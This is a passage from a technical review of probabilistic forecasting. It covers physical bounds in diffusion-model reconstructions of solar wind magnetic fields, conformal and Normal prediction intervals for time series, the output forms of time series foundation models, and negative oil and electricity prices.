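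Suppose the field lies along one line and measures 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2 nT. Then $r$ is 2, $m$ is 2.8, $v_s$ is 0.16 and $v_v$ is 4.

A variance is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. The mean magnitude cannot be smaller than $r$, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when added, while their lengths do not. The six numbers must also satisfy an equality, since both sides are the average squared length:

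$$m^2 + v_s = r^2 + v_v .$$

In the example, both sides equal 8.

The magnitude variance also has an upper limit. For two vectors with lengths $a_i$ and $a_j$, the dot product is at least $-a_ia_j$. Adding this inequality over all pairs gives $2\sum a_j^2 \le 25(m^2+r^2)$, and since $\sum a_j^2 = 5(m^2+v_s)$,

$$v_s \le \tfrac32 m^2 + \tfrac52 r^2 .$$

Lee proved that five vectors exist for every combination within these limits. The upper limit hardly matters in practice, but real measurements are often very close to the lower limits. In three quarters of the training cases, $r^2$ was on average more than 95% of $m^2$ in the bins around the gap. An error of 2 or 3% in either length is then enough to make $m$ smaller than $r$.

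### Why an average of possible states can be impossible

Suppose that, given the surrounding measurements, the field is a constant 5 nT and is equally likely to point in either of two opposite directions.

| State | Mean along the line | $m$ | $v_s$ | $v_v$ | $m^2+v_s$ | $r^2+v_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First field | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Opposite field | −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
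| Average of the two | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

No five vectors have the averages in the last row. A vector variance of zero means that all five are identical, and a mean of zero then means that all five are zero, which contradicts a mean magnitude of 5. In general, when the averages are substituted into the equality, its two sides differ by the total variance of the mean vector's components minus the variance of $m$. Both variances describe uncertainty about which state is true. Here the difference is 25 − 0 = 25.

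A diffusion model learns averages of this kind. When the noise is heavy, the correct average can violate the equality, so penalizing violations would push the network away from that average.

However, averaging cannot produce values below the two lower limits. An average of non-negative variances is non-negative, and the length of an average vector is at most the average length of the vectors. Lee's sampler ends by returning the network's estimate of such an average, so a perfectly trained network would never go below either limit. Samples below a limit must come from errors in what the network learned, as does the scatter around zero in rain forecasts from unbounded weather models.

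### Penalties, a derived variance and two Normal forecasts

In the plain diffusion model, the network predicts all six quantities in the twelve hidden bins. Two other versions add a penalty to the training loss. Lee uses the network's first prediction to jump to the lightest noise level, then has the network predict again. The penalty is computed from this second prediction to avoid penalising the averages that the network predicts under heavy noise.

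The *full penalty* is the square of $m^2+v_s-r^2-v_v$, which is zero for any real bin. The *magnitude penalty* leaves out the variances and is the square of $m^2-r^2$. It adapts a check in *PISCES* (Lee and March, 2026), a system for detecting solar wind anomalies. That check compares the squared magnitude with the sum of the squared components minute by minute. The two are equal for a single vector, but $m^2-r^2$ is 3.84 for the example bin, so even a perfect reconstruction would have a nonzero magnitude penalty.

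A fourth version predicts five quantities and derives the last from $v_v = m^2+v_s-r^2$. The equality then always holds, but values can still fall below their lower limits. If the network predicts 5 for $m$, 4.9 for $r$ and −0.1 for $v_s$, the formula gives a vector variance of 0.89, but the magnitude variance is still negative.

The first Normal forecast, *Normal interpolation*, draws a straight line across the gap and adds errors from a Normal distribution fitted to past interpolation errors. *Normal regression* lets the mean error depend on all the measurements around the gap and derives $v_v$ as above. Each uses the same error covariance for every gap.

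The data cover 2005 to 2024. Lee trained on the first half of each year and tested on 480 gaps in August and September, with 39 samples per gap from each model. A 90% interval runs from the second-smallest to the second-largest sample.

### The energy score

The *energy score* is the CRPS for several quantities at once. It replaces the absolute difference between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers:

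$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y) = E\lVert X-y\rVert - \tfrac12 E\lVert X-X'\rVert ,$$

with $X$ and $X'$ drawn from the forecast as before. Like the CRPS, it is a proper score. Here each list has 60 entries, five quantities in twelve bins, all standardised so that nanotesla and squared nanotesla are comparable. Lee leaves out the vector variance because the other five quantities determine it.

The table gives the results, averaged over three training runs for each diffusion model. "Outside limits" is the share of sampled bins in which $m$ or $v_s$ was impossible, and the last column is the average absolute difference between the two sides of the equality.

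| Method | Energy score | Energy score, clipped | 90% coverage | 90% coverage, clipped | Outside limits | Equality error (nT²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion | 1.888 | 1.869 | 72.8% | 71.0% | 50.4% | 2.96 |
| Diffusion, magnitude penalty | 1.882 | 1.876 | 69.4% | 69.6% | 37.8% | 3.73 |
| Diffusion, full penalty | 1.885 | 1.866 | 70.0% | 71.1% | 55.7% | 2.68 |
| Diffusion, derived variance | 1.785 | 1.784 | 75.7% | 75.8% | 48.8% | 0 |
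| Normal regression | 1.935 | 2.035 | 94.0% | 93.5% | 74.6% | 0 |
| Normal interpolation | 2.125 | 2.229 | 94.3% | 93.6% | 77.7% | 15.49 |
| Straight line | 2.393 | 2.393 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.46 |
| Last value repeated | 3.067 | 3.067 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0 |

Each point on the straight line is a weighted average of two measured bins. Averaging these real values keeps the line within the limits but breaks the equality. Repeating the last measured bin satisfies every condition but has the worst score.

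The shares outside the limits understate how much worse the Normal forecasts were at staying within them, because a tiny violation counts as much as a large one. Moving impossible values back within the limits shifted the Normal interpolation samples by an average distance of 2.14, compared with 0.13 for plain diffusion.

### Where each forecast did well

The Normal regression did better than plain diffusion on the three vector components alone, with an energy score of 1.573 against 1.635. These components can be positive or negative and have no nearby bound. Plain diffusion did better only when the score included the mean magnitude and its variance, both of which lie close to a limit.

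Coverage also differed most for the magnitude variance. Plain diffusion's 90% intervals contained 83–84% of the values for each vector component but only 41% of the magnitude variances. The Normal regression's 90% intervals contained 98% of the magnitude variances, because they were very wide and reached far below zero. In two hours that Lee plots, about 45% of the Normal regression's magnitude variances were negative, which implies a mean of only about an eighth of the standard deviation. Over all five quantities, its 50% intervals covered 75.6% of values, which is further from 50% than plain diffusion's 35.5%. The Normal forecast's good coverage at 90% therefore depends partly on the level chosen, as it did in the exponential example.

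The version with a derived variance had the best energy score, and most of its advantage over plain diffusion came from more widely spread samples. Dropping the sixth quantity also changed the training loss, so the equality itself may not explain the better score. This version's intervals for the magnitude variance were no better than plain diffusion's, and most of the values they missed fell below the interval.

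The full penalty lowered the equality error by only 9% and the energy score by only 0.003. When Lee resampled the test years, the 95% interval for the difference in energy score ran from −0.035 to 0.024. A penalty ten times stronger reduced the equality error much more, but in one training run the share of bins outside the limits rose from 16% to 44%.

Samples can also satisfy the equality and still be unrealistic, as a simulation shows. The simulated field switches at random between two states, so Lee could compute the exact average that a diffusion network tries to learn. After the same jump from heavy noise that the penalties use, the equality error was almost zero. But in all 2,688 cases where the hidden stretch began and ended in the same state, the reconstruction never left that state. The true probability of this is 18%. Sampling in 25 steps nearly removed the problem, with an energy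 score of 4.26 compared with 4.22 for the true distribution.

### Why clipping made the Normal forecasts worse

Lee's clipping rule keeps the mean vector, raises $m$ to $r$ if $m$ is too small, moves $v_s$ to the nearest limit and recomputes $v_v$. The result is always within the possible range. Clipping brought the Normal samples closer to the measurements on average but raised both energy scores by about 0.10.

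The reason is that the score subtracts a term for spread, half the average distance between samples. For the Normal regression, that term fell by 0.258, while the average distance to the measurements fell by only 0.158.

For example, suppose the magnitude variance is close to zero in two bins, and a forecast consists of two samples, (−1, 1) and (1, −1).

| | Average distance to (0, 0) | Half the distance between samples | Energy score |
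|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| After clipping to (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The CRPS for each bin is zero both before and after clipping. Clipping at a fixed bound never worsens the CRPS of a single quantity, because it only removes probability from values the outcome cannot take, but it can worsen the energy score. In Lee's results too, clipping worsened the joint score of the Normal forecasts, although it slightly improved their CRPS averaged over the separate quantities.

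Clipping did more harm to forecasts of the magnetic energy of the whole hour, which is proportional to the average of $m^2+v_s$ over the twelve bins. Before clipping, the Normal regression had a CRPS of 1.05 trillionths of a joule per cubic metre, the best of any method, compared with 2.86 for plain diffusion. Negative variances in some bins had offset variances that were too high in others. Clipping raises the negative variances to zero, which removes that offset. For example, if a Normal forecast has a mean of 0.1 standard deviations, clipping at zero raises the mean to 0.45. After clipping, the CRPS more than doubled, and coverage fell from 94.0% to 67.5% even though the intervals became wider. The share of measurements below the interval rose from 3% to 31%.

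### How firm the ranking is

Each diffusion model had only three training runs. Plain diffusion scored 1.83, 1.88 and 1.96, so one run did worse than the Normal regression, which scored 1.935. All three runs with a derived variance did better than the Normal regression. About half of plain diffusion's lead over Normal interpolation comes from a single year, 2024.

Lee also chose the model settings and penalty strengths after looking at test results, so the diffusion scores may be better than they would be on new data. The hidden hours came from complete records, which were available for only 13% of possible starting times. Real gaps may occur under different conditions. For instance, OMNI can lack data when the field varies too little to estimate when the measured wind will reach Earth.

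### Guaranteed bounds in diffusion

None of these diffusion models has the lower limits built in, but reflection is one way to impose them. In *Reflected Diffusion Models*, Lou and Ermon (2023) add noise that bounces off the boundary, and reverse it with a sampler that also bounces. In *Diffusion Models for Constrained Domains* (2023), a sample that hits the boundary during a step turns back and travels the remaining distance. A step of −0.15 from 0.10 therefore ends at 0.05, whereas clipping would put it at zero. Many image models clip at every step, but Lou and Ermon point out that the network then receives samples unlike those it was trained on. Their method requires a range bounded on every side, and they tested it on images, not forecasts.

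Another way is to transform the data. *Mirror Diffusion Models for Constrained and Watermarked Generation* (2023) maps a bounded region to an unbounded space, runs ordinary diffusion there and maps the samples back. For a positive quantity, the map can be the logarithm. In *Tweedie's Formulae and Diffusion Generative Models Beyond Gaussian*, Tang, Touzi and colleagues (2026) instead multiply the data by noise, which keeps positive values positive. With suitable settings, this is the same as adding Normal noise to the logarithm. They generated images and financial series but did not score forecasts. For the solar wind, a model of $\log v_s$ and $\log(m-r)$ would keep samples above both lower limits, but Lee did not try one.

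Equality constraints need a different approach because a sample must lie exactly on a surface. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, 2026) adjusts the noisy sample until the network's prediction from it satisfies the constraint, then adds fresh noise and repeats. Without the fresh noise, samples tend to collect at the nearest allowed points instead of following the right distribution. The method satisfies constraints only to within a stated tolerance.

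Reflection and logarithms both work poorly for quantities that are often exactly zero. In *Generative AI models enable efficient and physically consistent sea-ice simulations*, Finn, Bocquet and colleagues (2025) argue that models with reflection or similar barriers never reach the bound, so they would put a little ice everywhere in the Arctic. Their own model uses flow matching with a censored Normal loss, which is low when predictions are well below zero where there is no ice. The sampler clips its estimate of the final state at every step, so exact zeros can occur.

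Over ten days, the average of 16 forecasts from Finn and colleagues' model had about 20% lower root-mean-square error than a single forecast from a network trained on squared error. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the bound, because the two networks also differ in design and averaging several forecasts itself lowers squared error. Finn and colleagues report that the censored loss also performed better than ordinary flow matching in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. After ten days, the ensemble's spread was about 80% of its typical error.

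## Time series: conformal intervals and resampled histories

A forecaster with only a single-number forecast can build an interval around it from past forecast errors. *Conformal prediction* does this without assuming a distribution, and it guarantees coverage if the past and future errors are exchangeable (equally likely to occur in any order). Its most common form adds and subtracts the same margin, so the lower limit for sales or solar power can be negative, as it can with a Normal forecast.

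### A conformal interval from nine errors

The usual version is *split conformal prediction*, which Sabashvili (2026) describes in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*. Suppose a bakery forecasts its daily rye bread sales in kilograms and wants 80% intervals.

1. Split the past data into two parts and fit the model to the first part only.
2. Forecast the days in the second part and subtract each forecast from the outcome. Suppose nine held-out days give errors of −3.0, −2.6, −2.1, −1.7, −1.2, −0.4, 0.8, 4.0 and 9.0 kg.
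3. Drop the signs and sort the errors: 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.7, 2.1, 2.6, 3.0, 4.0, 9.0.
4. With $n$ held-out errors, take the one whose rank is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. Here that is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, and the eighth error is 4.0.
5. Add this margin to each new forecast and subtract it. A forecast of 3 kg gives an interval from −1 to 7 kg.

The rule uses $n+1$ because the new day will add a tenth error. If all orderings of the ten errors are equally likely, the new one has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and therefore below 4.0. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution. A 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out errors, because with fewer the required rank is higher than $n$.

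### The guarantee, and why time series strain it

If $q$ is the margin and $\hat y$ the forecast, the guarantee is

$$P(\hat y - q \le Y \le \hat y + q) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The guarantee holds when the held-out cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, which means that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee holds for bad models as well as good ones, but a bad model's intervals are wide.

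The probability is an average over all cases. If a sixth of the bakery's days are busy, its 90% intervals could contain 98% of outcomes on ordinary days and only 50% on busy ones.

Time series are rarely exchangeable. The held-out errors all come from before the forecast, and errors on neighbouring days tend to be alike. If the bakery's sales have doubled since the held-out days, its errors have probably grown too, making a margin of 4 kg too small. Manokhin (2026) notes in *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* that no conformal method guarantees coverage for time series in general. Some methods guarantee it only as a long-run average, and others require the dependence between errors to fade with time. Manokhin also cites recent proofs that split conformal intervals can lose only a limited amount of coverage through dependence.

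### Negative limits and lopsided errors

Clipping the bakery's interval at zero would keep its coverage but leave the upper limit at 7 kg. The bakery's errors are skewed, and on the only held-out day outside the margin, sales were 9 kg above the forecast.

For the exponential outcome with mean 2, a symmetric conformal interval is almost the same as the Normal one. With plenty of held-out data, the margin around a forecast of 2 is 3.99, so the 95% interval runs from −1.99 to 5.99, compared with −1.92 to 5.92 for the Normal forecast. The conformal interval corrects the Normal forecast's small coverage error, giving exactly 95% coverage, but has the same other faults. It still includes negative values, all its misses are still on the high side, and its expected interval score is still 12.0.

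Keeping the signs of the errors allows for skewness. A new error has an 80% chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the nine errors, −3 and 9 kg. A forecast of 3 kg therefore gives an interval from 0 to 12 kg, with a 10% chance of a miss on each side. But a forecast of 2 kg would still give a lower limit of −1 kg.

Transforming the data keeps a forecast interval within its bounds. *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025) describes a forecasting system in Google's BigQuery database that does this for an outcome $x$ between limits $a$ and $b$. The system forecasts $\log\frac{x-a}{b-x}$, which has no limits, builds a Normal interval on that scale and converts the ends back. With limits of 0 and 100, a forecast of 10 and a margin of 1.5 on the transformed scale, the interval runs from 2.4 to 33.2. A conformal margin would work the same way and keep its guarantee, because converting the ends back doesn't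 change which outcomes lie between them. The method fails for outcomes exactly on a limit, where the transformation is undefined.

### Conformalised quantile regression

*Conformalised quantile regression* starts from a model that forecasts a lower and an upper quantile, $\hat q_{\text{lo}}$ and $\hat q_{\text{hi}}$, trained with the pinball loss. For each held-out case it computes

$$s_i = \max\left(\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x_i) - y_i,\; y_i - \hat q_{\text{hi}}(x_i)\right).$$

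This number is positive if the outcome fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside. The method ranks these numbers as before and sets $Q$ to the one with rank $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. The new interval runs from $\hat q_{\text{lo}} - Q$ to $\hat q_{\text{hi}} + Q$. It has the same guarantee as split conformal prediction, under the same condition.

Suppose the bakery's model has a median of 3 kg and an 80% interval from 0.5 to 9 kg. If the model's intervals were too narrow on the held-out days and $Q$ is 0.8, the interval becomes −0.3 to 9.8 kg. If they were too wide and $Q$ is −0.3, it becomes 0.8 to 8.7 kg. Both intervals extend further above the median than below it. The width can also vary from day to day, which it cannot with a single margin.

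The lower limit is negative whenever $Q$ is larger than the lower quantile. This is most likely on quiet days, when the lower quantile is close to zero. It can happen even if the network cannot output a negative quantile, because the correction comes afterwards. The correction is the same at both ends, so the skewness of the interval comes from the quantile model and not from the held-out errors.

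### Conformal and Normal intervals for monthly sales

In January 2026, Sabashvili compared seven conformal methods with ordinary Normal intervals, all at the 90% level. The data were more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries. Forecasts for the next 12 months came from ARIMA, a standard method that predicts a series from its own recent values and errors. The Normal interval $h$ months ahead is the forecast plus or minus $1.645\,\hat\sigma_h$.

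| Method | How it sets the interval | Reached 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | estimated standard deviation for each month ahead | yes |
| Split conformal by horizon | ranks errors separately for each month ahead | yes |
| Adaptive conformal | changes the target level after each hit or miss | yes |
| Adaptive with error forecasts | also predicts the next errors | yes |
| Conformal across series | pools errors from many series | yes, for the whole 12 months |
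| Cross-validated conformal | ranks errors from several past periods | no |
| Ensemble conformal (EnbPI) | ranks errors of models that did not train on the case | no |
| Sequential conformal (SPCI) | predicts error quantiles from recent errors | no, the lowest |

The adaptive method uses the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With a target of 10% and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers the allowed miss rate by 4.5 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.5. The two balance when one interval in ten misses. The method that pools errors across series aims to contain all 12 months at once, so it sets each month's interval at 99.2%. Those intervals are wide, and their interval scores were significantly worse than the best methods'.

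In Sabashvili's comparison, split conformal by horizon, adaptive conformal and Normal intervals had the best interval scores, with no significant difference between them. On a larger set of series, split conformal came first, Normal intervals second and adaptive conformal third. Sabashvili reports average ranks, so the size of split conformal's advantage is unclear.

Like the Normal intervals, the winning method uses a symmetric margin, so it cannot have won by allowing for skewness. Its intervals can also include negative sales. It may have won because its margins matched the real errors better than ARIMA's estimated standard deviations did. The software could also have affected the result, because Sabashvili ran the Normal intervals in one forecasting library and the winning method in another.

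### DeepNPTS and conformal seasonal pools

NPTS samples its forecasts from a series' past values, whereas conformal methods reuse past errors. It gives more weight to recent values, and SeasonalNPTS also favours values from the same point in the season, such as the same hour of the day. DeepNPTS trains a neural network to choose the weights. All three can forecast only values that appear in the history, so they cannot forecast negative sales if past sales were never negative.

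In May 2026 Manokhin compared these methods with a new one, *conformal seasonal pools*, which needs no training. To forecast tomorrow's value at 10:00, it draws half its samples from past values at 10:00. For the other half, it adds randomly chosen past day-to-day changes to today's value at 10:00. Like conformal prediction, the second half uses held-out errors, but Manokhin gives no coverage guarantee.

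The test used the six datasets from DeepNPTS's original evaluation: electricity use, exchange rates, solar power, taxi trips, road traffic and Wikipedia page views. Each method made 380 forecasts, covering 24 hours or 30 days. The CRPS figures are relative to the median method, and lower is better.

| Method | Relative CRPS | Coverage of 95% intervals | Minutes for all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
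| Conformal seasonal pools | 0.92 | 89% | 0.27 |
| SeasonalNPTS | 0.96 | 91% | 0.31 |
| Recent values only | 1.04 | 70% | 0.32 |
| DeepNPTS | 1.26 | 66% | 153 |
| NPTS | 1.43 | 95% | 0.44 |

DeepNPTS assumes no family of distributions, yet its 95% intervals missed a third of outcomes. The misses were clustered, with the intervals covering 82% of outcomes in the median forecast but almost none in the worst tenth of forecasts. A network that puts most of its weight on a few past values will produce narrow intervals, whether or not it assumes a Normal distribution. NPTS had exactly the right coverage but the worst CRPS, so good coverage did not make its forecasts useful.

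DeepNPTS had a lower average pinball loss than seasonal pools over the levels 0.1 to 0.9 (0.388 against 0.405), although Manokhin concludes that the pools beat it on every measure. That conclusion does hold for the tests that compared the methods forecast by forecast. Manokhin also reports that the pools' coverage was at least 95% on every dataset, which is impossible because their average coverage was 89%.

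The test may also have put DeepNPTS at a disadvantage. Its network is meant to learn from many related series, but Manokhin retrained it on each series separately, without tuning. The comparison didn't include a Normal forecast, so it doesn't show that one would have been better calibrated.

Seasonal pools can produce impossible values, such as negative solar power at midnight. The starting value is zero, but the method adds changes from all hours of the day. If half the hours are dark and daytime output rises as often as it falls, a quarter of the changes are negative. An eighth of all samples for midnight would then be below zero, and so would the lower end of the 95% interval. The interval would still contain the true output of zero, so these samples would not lower the measured coverage.

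### Five ways to train the same networks

*Engression* trains a network to produce samples directly. It adds random noise to the network's inputs, so that each run gives a different forecast. In *EngressionTS*, Tomar, Pathak and Chakraborty (2026) apply it to common forecasting networks. During training, each case goes through the network twice, and the loss is the energy score of the two forecasts. The score includes a term that lowers the loss when the two forecasts are further apart, which helps keep the network from learning to ignore the noise. Once trained, the network makes 100 forecasts with different noise, and these form the predictive distribution.

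In November 2026, Tomar and colleagues compared engression with four alternatives on 11 networks. The data were hourly solar power from 137 plants in Alabama, electricity use by 370 customers, and traffic at 963 sensors around San Francisco, all forecast 24 hours ahead. The table shows how often each method had the lowest CRPS among the 33 combinations of network and dataset, and its median coverage across the 11 networks. The target coverage was 95%.

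| Method | Lowest CRPS | Coverage, solar | Coverage, electricity | Coverage, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal likelihood | 6 | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Quantile regression | 7 | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| Split conformal | 0 (1 tie) | 73% | 79% | 80% |
| Conformalised quantiles | 0 | 80% | 79% | 82% |
| Engression | 20 | 73% | 63% | 76% |

Engression had the best CRPS in 20 of the 33 combinations, but its intervals were usually much too narrow. The Normal forecasts had the best coverage on all three datasets. On solar power, TiDE, a fairly simple network, had a CRPS of 0.402 with the Normal likelihood and 0.329 with engression. The Normal intervals were three times as wide and contained 98% of outcomes, compared with 76% for engression.

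The other three methods probably had low coverage for a different reason. The quantile models learned only the levels 0.1 to 0.9, which give an 80% interval at most, and their coverage was close to 80%. Both conformal methods also had coverage near 80% in most cases, so Tomar and colleagues may have calibrated them for that level. The table therefore doesn't show that conformal intervals failed.

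The Normal likelihood was less reliable than its medians suggest. With this likelihood, one traffic network had a CRPS of 1.673, compared with 0.126 for quantiles, and another had a coverage of only 22%. All networks used default settings, and the ten repetitions behind each result varied only the random draws after training, so retraining might remove some of these failures. Engression's loss also allows negative solar power forecasts, which the software can optionally clip.

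### What general-purpose models output

A general-purpose forecasting model learns from many series and then forecasts new ones without further training. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) sorted these models by the form of their output.

| Form | What the model outputs | Examples | What limits the forecast's range |
|---|---|---|---|
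| Parametric | parameters of a distribution or mixture | Lag-Llama, Moirai 1, Toto 1.0 | the chosen family |
| Bins | a probability for each range of values | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS | the outermost bins |
| Quantiles | values at fixed levels | Chronos-2, TimesFM, TiRex | nothing, unless the developers add a bound |
| Samples | possible future paths | Sundial, TimeDiT | only what the model has learned |

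A forecast that assigns probabilities to bins has limits, but they may not match the limits of the quantity being forecast. *Baguan-TS* (2026) describes a model that subtracts a series' recent mean, divides by its standard deviation, and spreads 5,000 bins evenly from −10 to 10. For a product with mean sales of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, zero sales corresponds to −1 on this scale. The 2,250 bins below that point represent negative sales, and the network has to learn to give them no probability.

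Quantiles have become the usual choice among the leading models. *Toto 2.0* (2026) describes a switch to nine quantiles for numerical stability. The first version of Toto used a mixture of Student's t distributions, which are symmetric with heavier tails than the Normal. The mixture became unstable as the developers scaled up the model, and it diverged when predictions approached zero. *Timestral* (2026) reports first place on three benchmarks for a family of models released in October, which also output quantiles.

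Some quantile models, including Toto 2.0, forecast only quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, so they cannot give a 95% interval without extrapolation. The benchmark *It's TIME* (2026) evaluates all its quantile models at nine levels in that range, even those that can forecast more extreme quantiles, such as Chronos-2. *Chronos-2* (2026) compares the model with others that support extreme quantiles and finds it the best calibrated in 23 of 24 comparisons.

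Separate quantiles for each day also leave out how the days are related. Suppose sales on each of two days have a standard deviation of 2. The total has a standard deviation of 2.8 if the days are independent, 4 if they always rise and fall together, and 0 if they always offset each other. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that forecasts for single steps cannot determine the spread of such a total without further assumptions. Sampled paths can if the model draws each path as a whole, but seasonal pools cannot because they draw each hour independently.

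Calibration figures for time series foundation models can hide errors that cancel out when forecasts for different horizons are pooled. If the 0.9 quantile exceeds 95% of outcomes one day ahead and 85% a week ahead, the two average to the correct 90%. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that the pooled error is never larger than the average of the errors at each step. Recalibrating the models on the earliest fifth of the forecasts reduced that average in 62% of model-dataset combinations.

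### Changing only the output

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained four new output layers for each of five pretrained models: a Normal distribution, a Student's t, a mixture of four families, and quantiles. They tested the models on six datasets, including shop sales, blood glucose and crime reports. The quantile, Student's t and mixture outputs were about equally well calibrated. The Normal output was clearly worse in most cases, and its intervals were consistently too wide.

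That result applies to intervals of 20% to 80%, the only ones Adler and colleagues used to measure overconfidence. In the exponential example, the Normal forecast's 80% interval was also too wide, but its 95% interval had almost the right coverage. The Normal outputs might therefore have looked better at 95%.

*MMPD*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 conference, kept the same Transformer network and changed the final layers and the training loss. Compared with a Normal distribution, a Student's t lowered the CRPS by an average of 4.6% over eight datasets, and a diffusion model lowered it by 5.7%. The difference came entirely from one dataset, signals from a complex dynamical system. On the other seven, both lowered the CRPS by 4.7%. The Student's t is symmetric and unbounded, so on those seven, heavier tails alone helped as much as a fully flexible shape. A mixture with a log-normal component,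 which cannot go below zero, sometimes produced such extreme values that its CRPS was infinite.

Heavy tails also matter for stock returns, which can be negative and so have no nearby bound. He and Zhang (2026), in *Heads, Not Backbones*, trained four networks on monthly S&P 500 returns from 1871 to 2023. They gave each network three outputs: a single number with a Normal error of constant width, a Normal distribution with a learned width, and a mixture of four Normals. Averaged over networks and horizons, the learned width improved the CRPS by about 1.3% and the mixture by a further 2.4%. The 90% intervals covered 96% of outcomes with the constant width, 88–96% with the learned width and 88–93% with the mixture. The order reversed for US Treasury yields and the euro–dollar exchange rate, where the simpler outputs did better.

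## Electricity and oil prices, which can fall below zero

Oil and electricity prices can fall below zero, so a model that allows only positive values, such as a log-normal forecast, gives no probability to negative prices that do occur. This is the opposite of the problem in most of the earlier cases, where a Normal forecast gave some probability to impossible values.

### The oil price on 20 April 2020

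US crude oil futures oblige anyone who holds them at expiry to make or take delivery of oil at Cushing, Oklahoma. In April 2020, little storage was left. On 20 April, the day before the May contract expired, its price fell from $17.73 a barrel to a settlement of −$37.63, according to the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2020). This was the first negative price since trading began in 1983 (EIA, *Low liquidity and limited available storage pushed WTI crude oil futures prices*, 2020).

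CME, which runs the exchange, had prepared for negative prices. On 8 April its clearing house, CME Clearing (2020), announced that it might change its options model if any month's contract settled between $8 and $11. The May contract fell through that whole range in one day. CME Clearing then announced the change, effective 22 April, in *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020).

The old models, Black 76 and Whaley, assume that the logarithm of the futures price is Normal. Bachelier's model assumes that the change in the price is Normal. If $F$ is today's futures price and $Z$ a standard Normal variable, the price at a later date is

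$$F\,e^{sZ-s^2/2} \;\text{ (Black 76)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad F + cZ \;\text{ (Bachelier)}.$$

The first expression is always positive, and it cannot start from a negative $F$ and recover. The second can have either sign.

The two models value a put option with a strike price of zero differently. The option gives its owner the right to sell oil for nothing, which is worth having only if the price is negative. Black 76 values it at zero. Bachelier's model, ignoring interest, values it at $c\,\varphi(F/c) - F\,\Phi(-F/c)$, which is 0.83 dollars when $F$ and $c$ are both 10 dollars. In that case the model gives negative prices a probability of 15.9%. The Normal forecast of an exponential outcome gave negative values the same probability, which was a fault there because an exponential outcome cannot be negative.

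A clearing house uses an options model to value positions and set collateral, not to forecast prices, and the model's probabilities partly reflect what traders pay to avoid risk. CME's decision shows that the model had to allow negative prices, but it isn't evidence that Normally distributed price changes predict oil prices well. If daily changes had a standard deviation of 5 dollars, the fall on 20 April was 11 standard deviations, and a Normal forecast would give a fall at least that large a probability of about $10^{-28}$.

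CME had already used Bachelier's model for options on the difference between two prices. In May it extended the model to four options on European natural gas, as announced in CME Clearing's *Valuation Model Change for Four Natural Gas Option Products* (2020). CME returned the oil options to the old models on 31 August, under CME Clearing's *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology* (2020).

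### Why electricity prices go negative

Negative prices are routine in electricity markets. A day-ahead auction sets a price for each hour of the next day, at the point where supply meets demand. According to SMARD, the data platform of Germany's network regulator, prices can go negative when inflexible generation is high and demand is low, typically on summer weekends and public holidays. Some power station operators would rather pay to keep running than stop and restart, and some wind and solar operators earn a subsidy for every unit they sell.

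Germany had 573 hours with negative electricity prices in 2025, or 6.5% of the year, up from 457 in 2024, according to its regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026). On 11 May 2025 the price fell to −€250.32 per megawatt-hour (MWh), pv magazine reported in *Net electricity prices for end customers fall below zero for first time* (2025). Spain had its first negative prices in 2024 and twice as many in 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2026), which also reported that BloombergNEF expected the pattern to continue in 2026. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) report in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* that hours with negative prices in Great Britain rose from 86 a year to 149 by 2025.

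### Logarithms and the inverse hyperbolic sine

Forecasters often transform prices before fitting a model so that a few spikes do not dominate the fit. The logarithm is the usual choice for positive quantities, but Hanus and Baruník (2023), in *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, rule it out for German prices because it is undefined at zero and below.

Adding a constant to every price before taking logs is a poor fix for negative prices. With a constant of €300, it fails if a price falls below −€300. A larger constant is safer but weakens the transformation. On a log scale with no constant added, a rise from €900 to €950 counts 12% as much as a rise from €90 to €140. With a constant of €500, it counts 43% as much, so price spikes keep much of their influence.

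Hanus and Baruník use the *inverse hyperbolic sine*, which is common in this field:

$$\operatorname{asinh}(u) = \log\left(u+\sqrt{u^2+1}\right), \qquad u = \frac{p - a}{b}.$$

Here $p$ is the price, $a$ the median of past prices and $b$ a measure of spread based on the median absolute deviation. The function is close to $u$ near zero and close to $\log(2u)$ for large positive $u$. Since $\operatorname{asinh}(-u) = -\operatorname{asinh}(u)$, it acts like a logarithm in both directions. With a median of €90 and a spread of €30, a price of €900 becomes 3.99, a price of zero becomes −1.82 and a price of −€250 becomes −3.12. A rise from €900 to €950 counts 5% as much as a rise from €90 to €140. To return to prices, the forecaster applies the hyperbolic sine, $\sinh(x) = (e^x-e^{-x})/2$.

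*Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) uses a gentler alternative, which keeps the sign of $u$ and replaces its size with $2(\sqrt{|u|+1}-1)$. This turns the price of €900 into 8.58.

### The Johnson SU distribution

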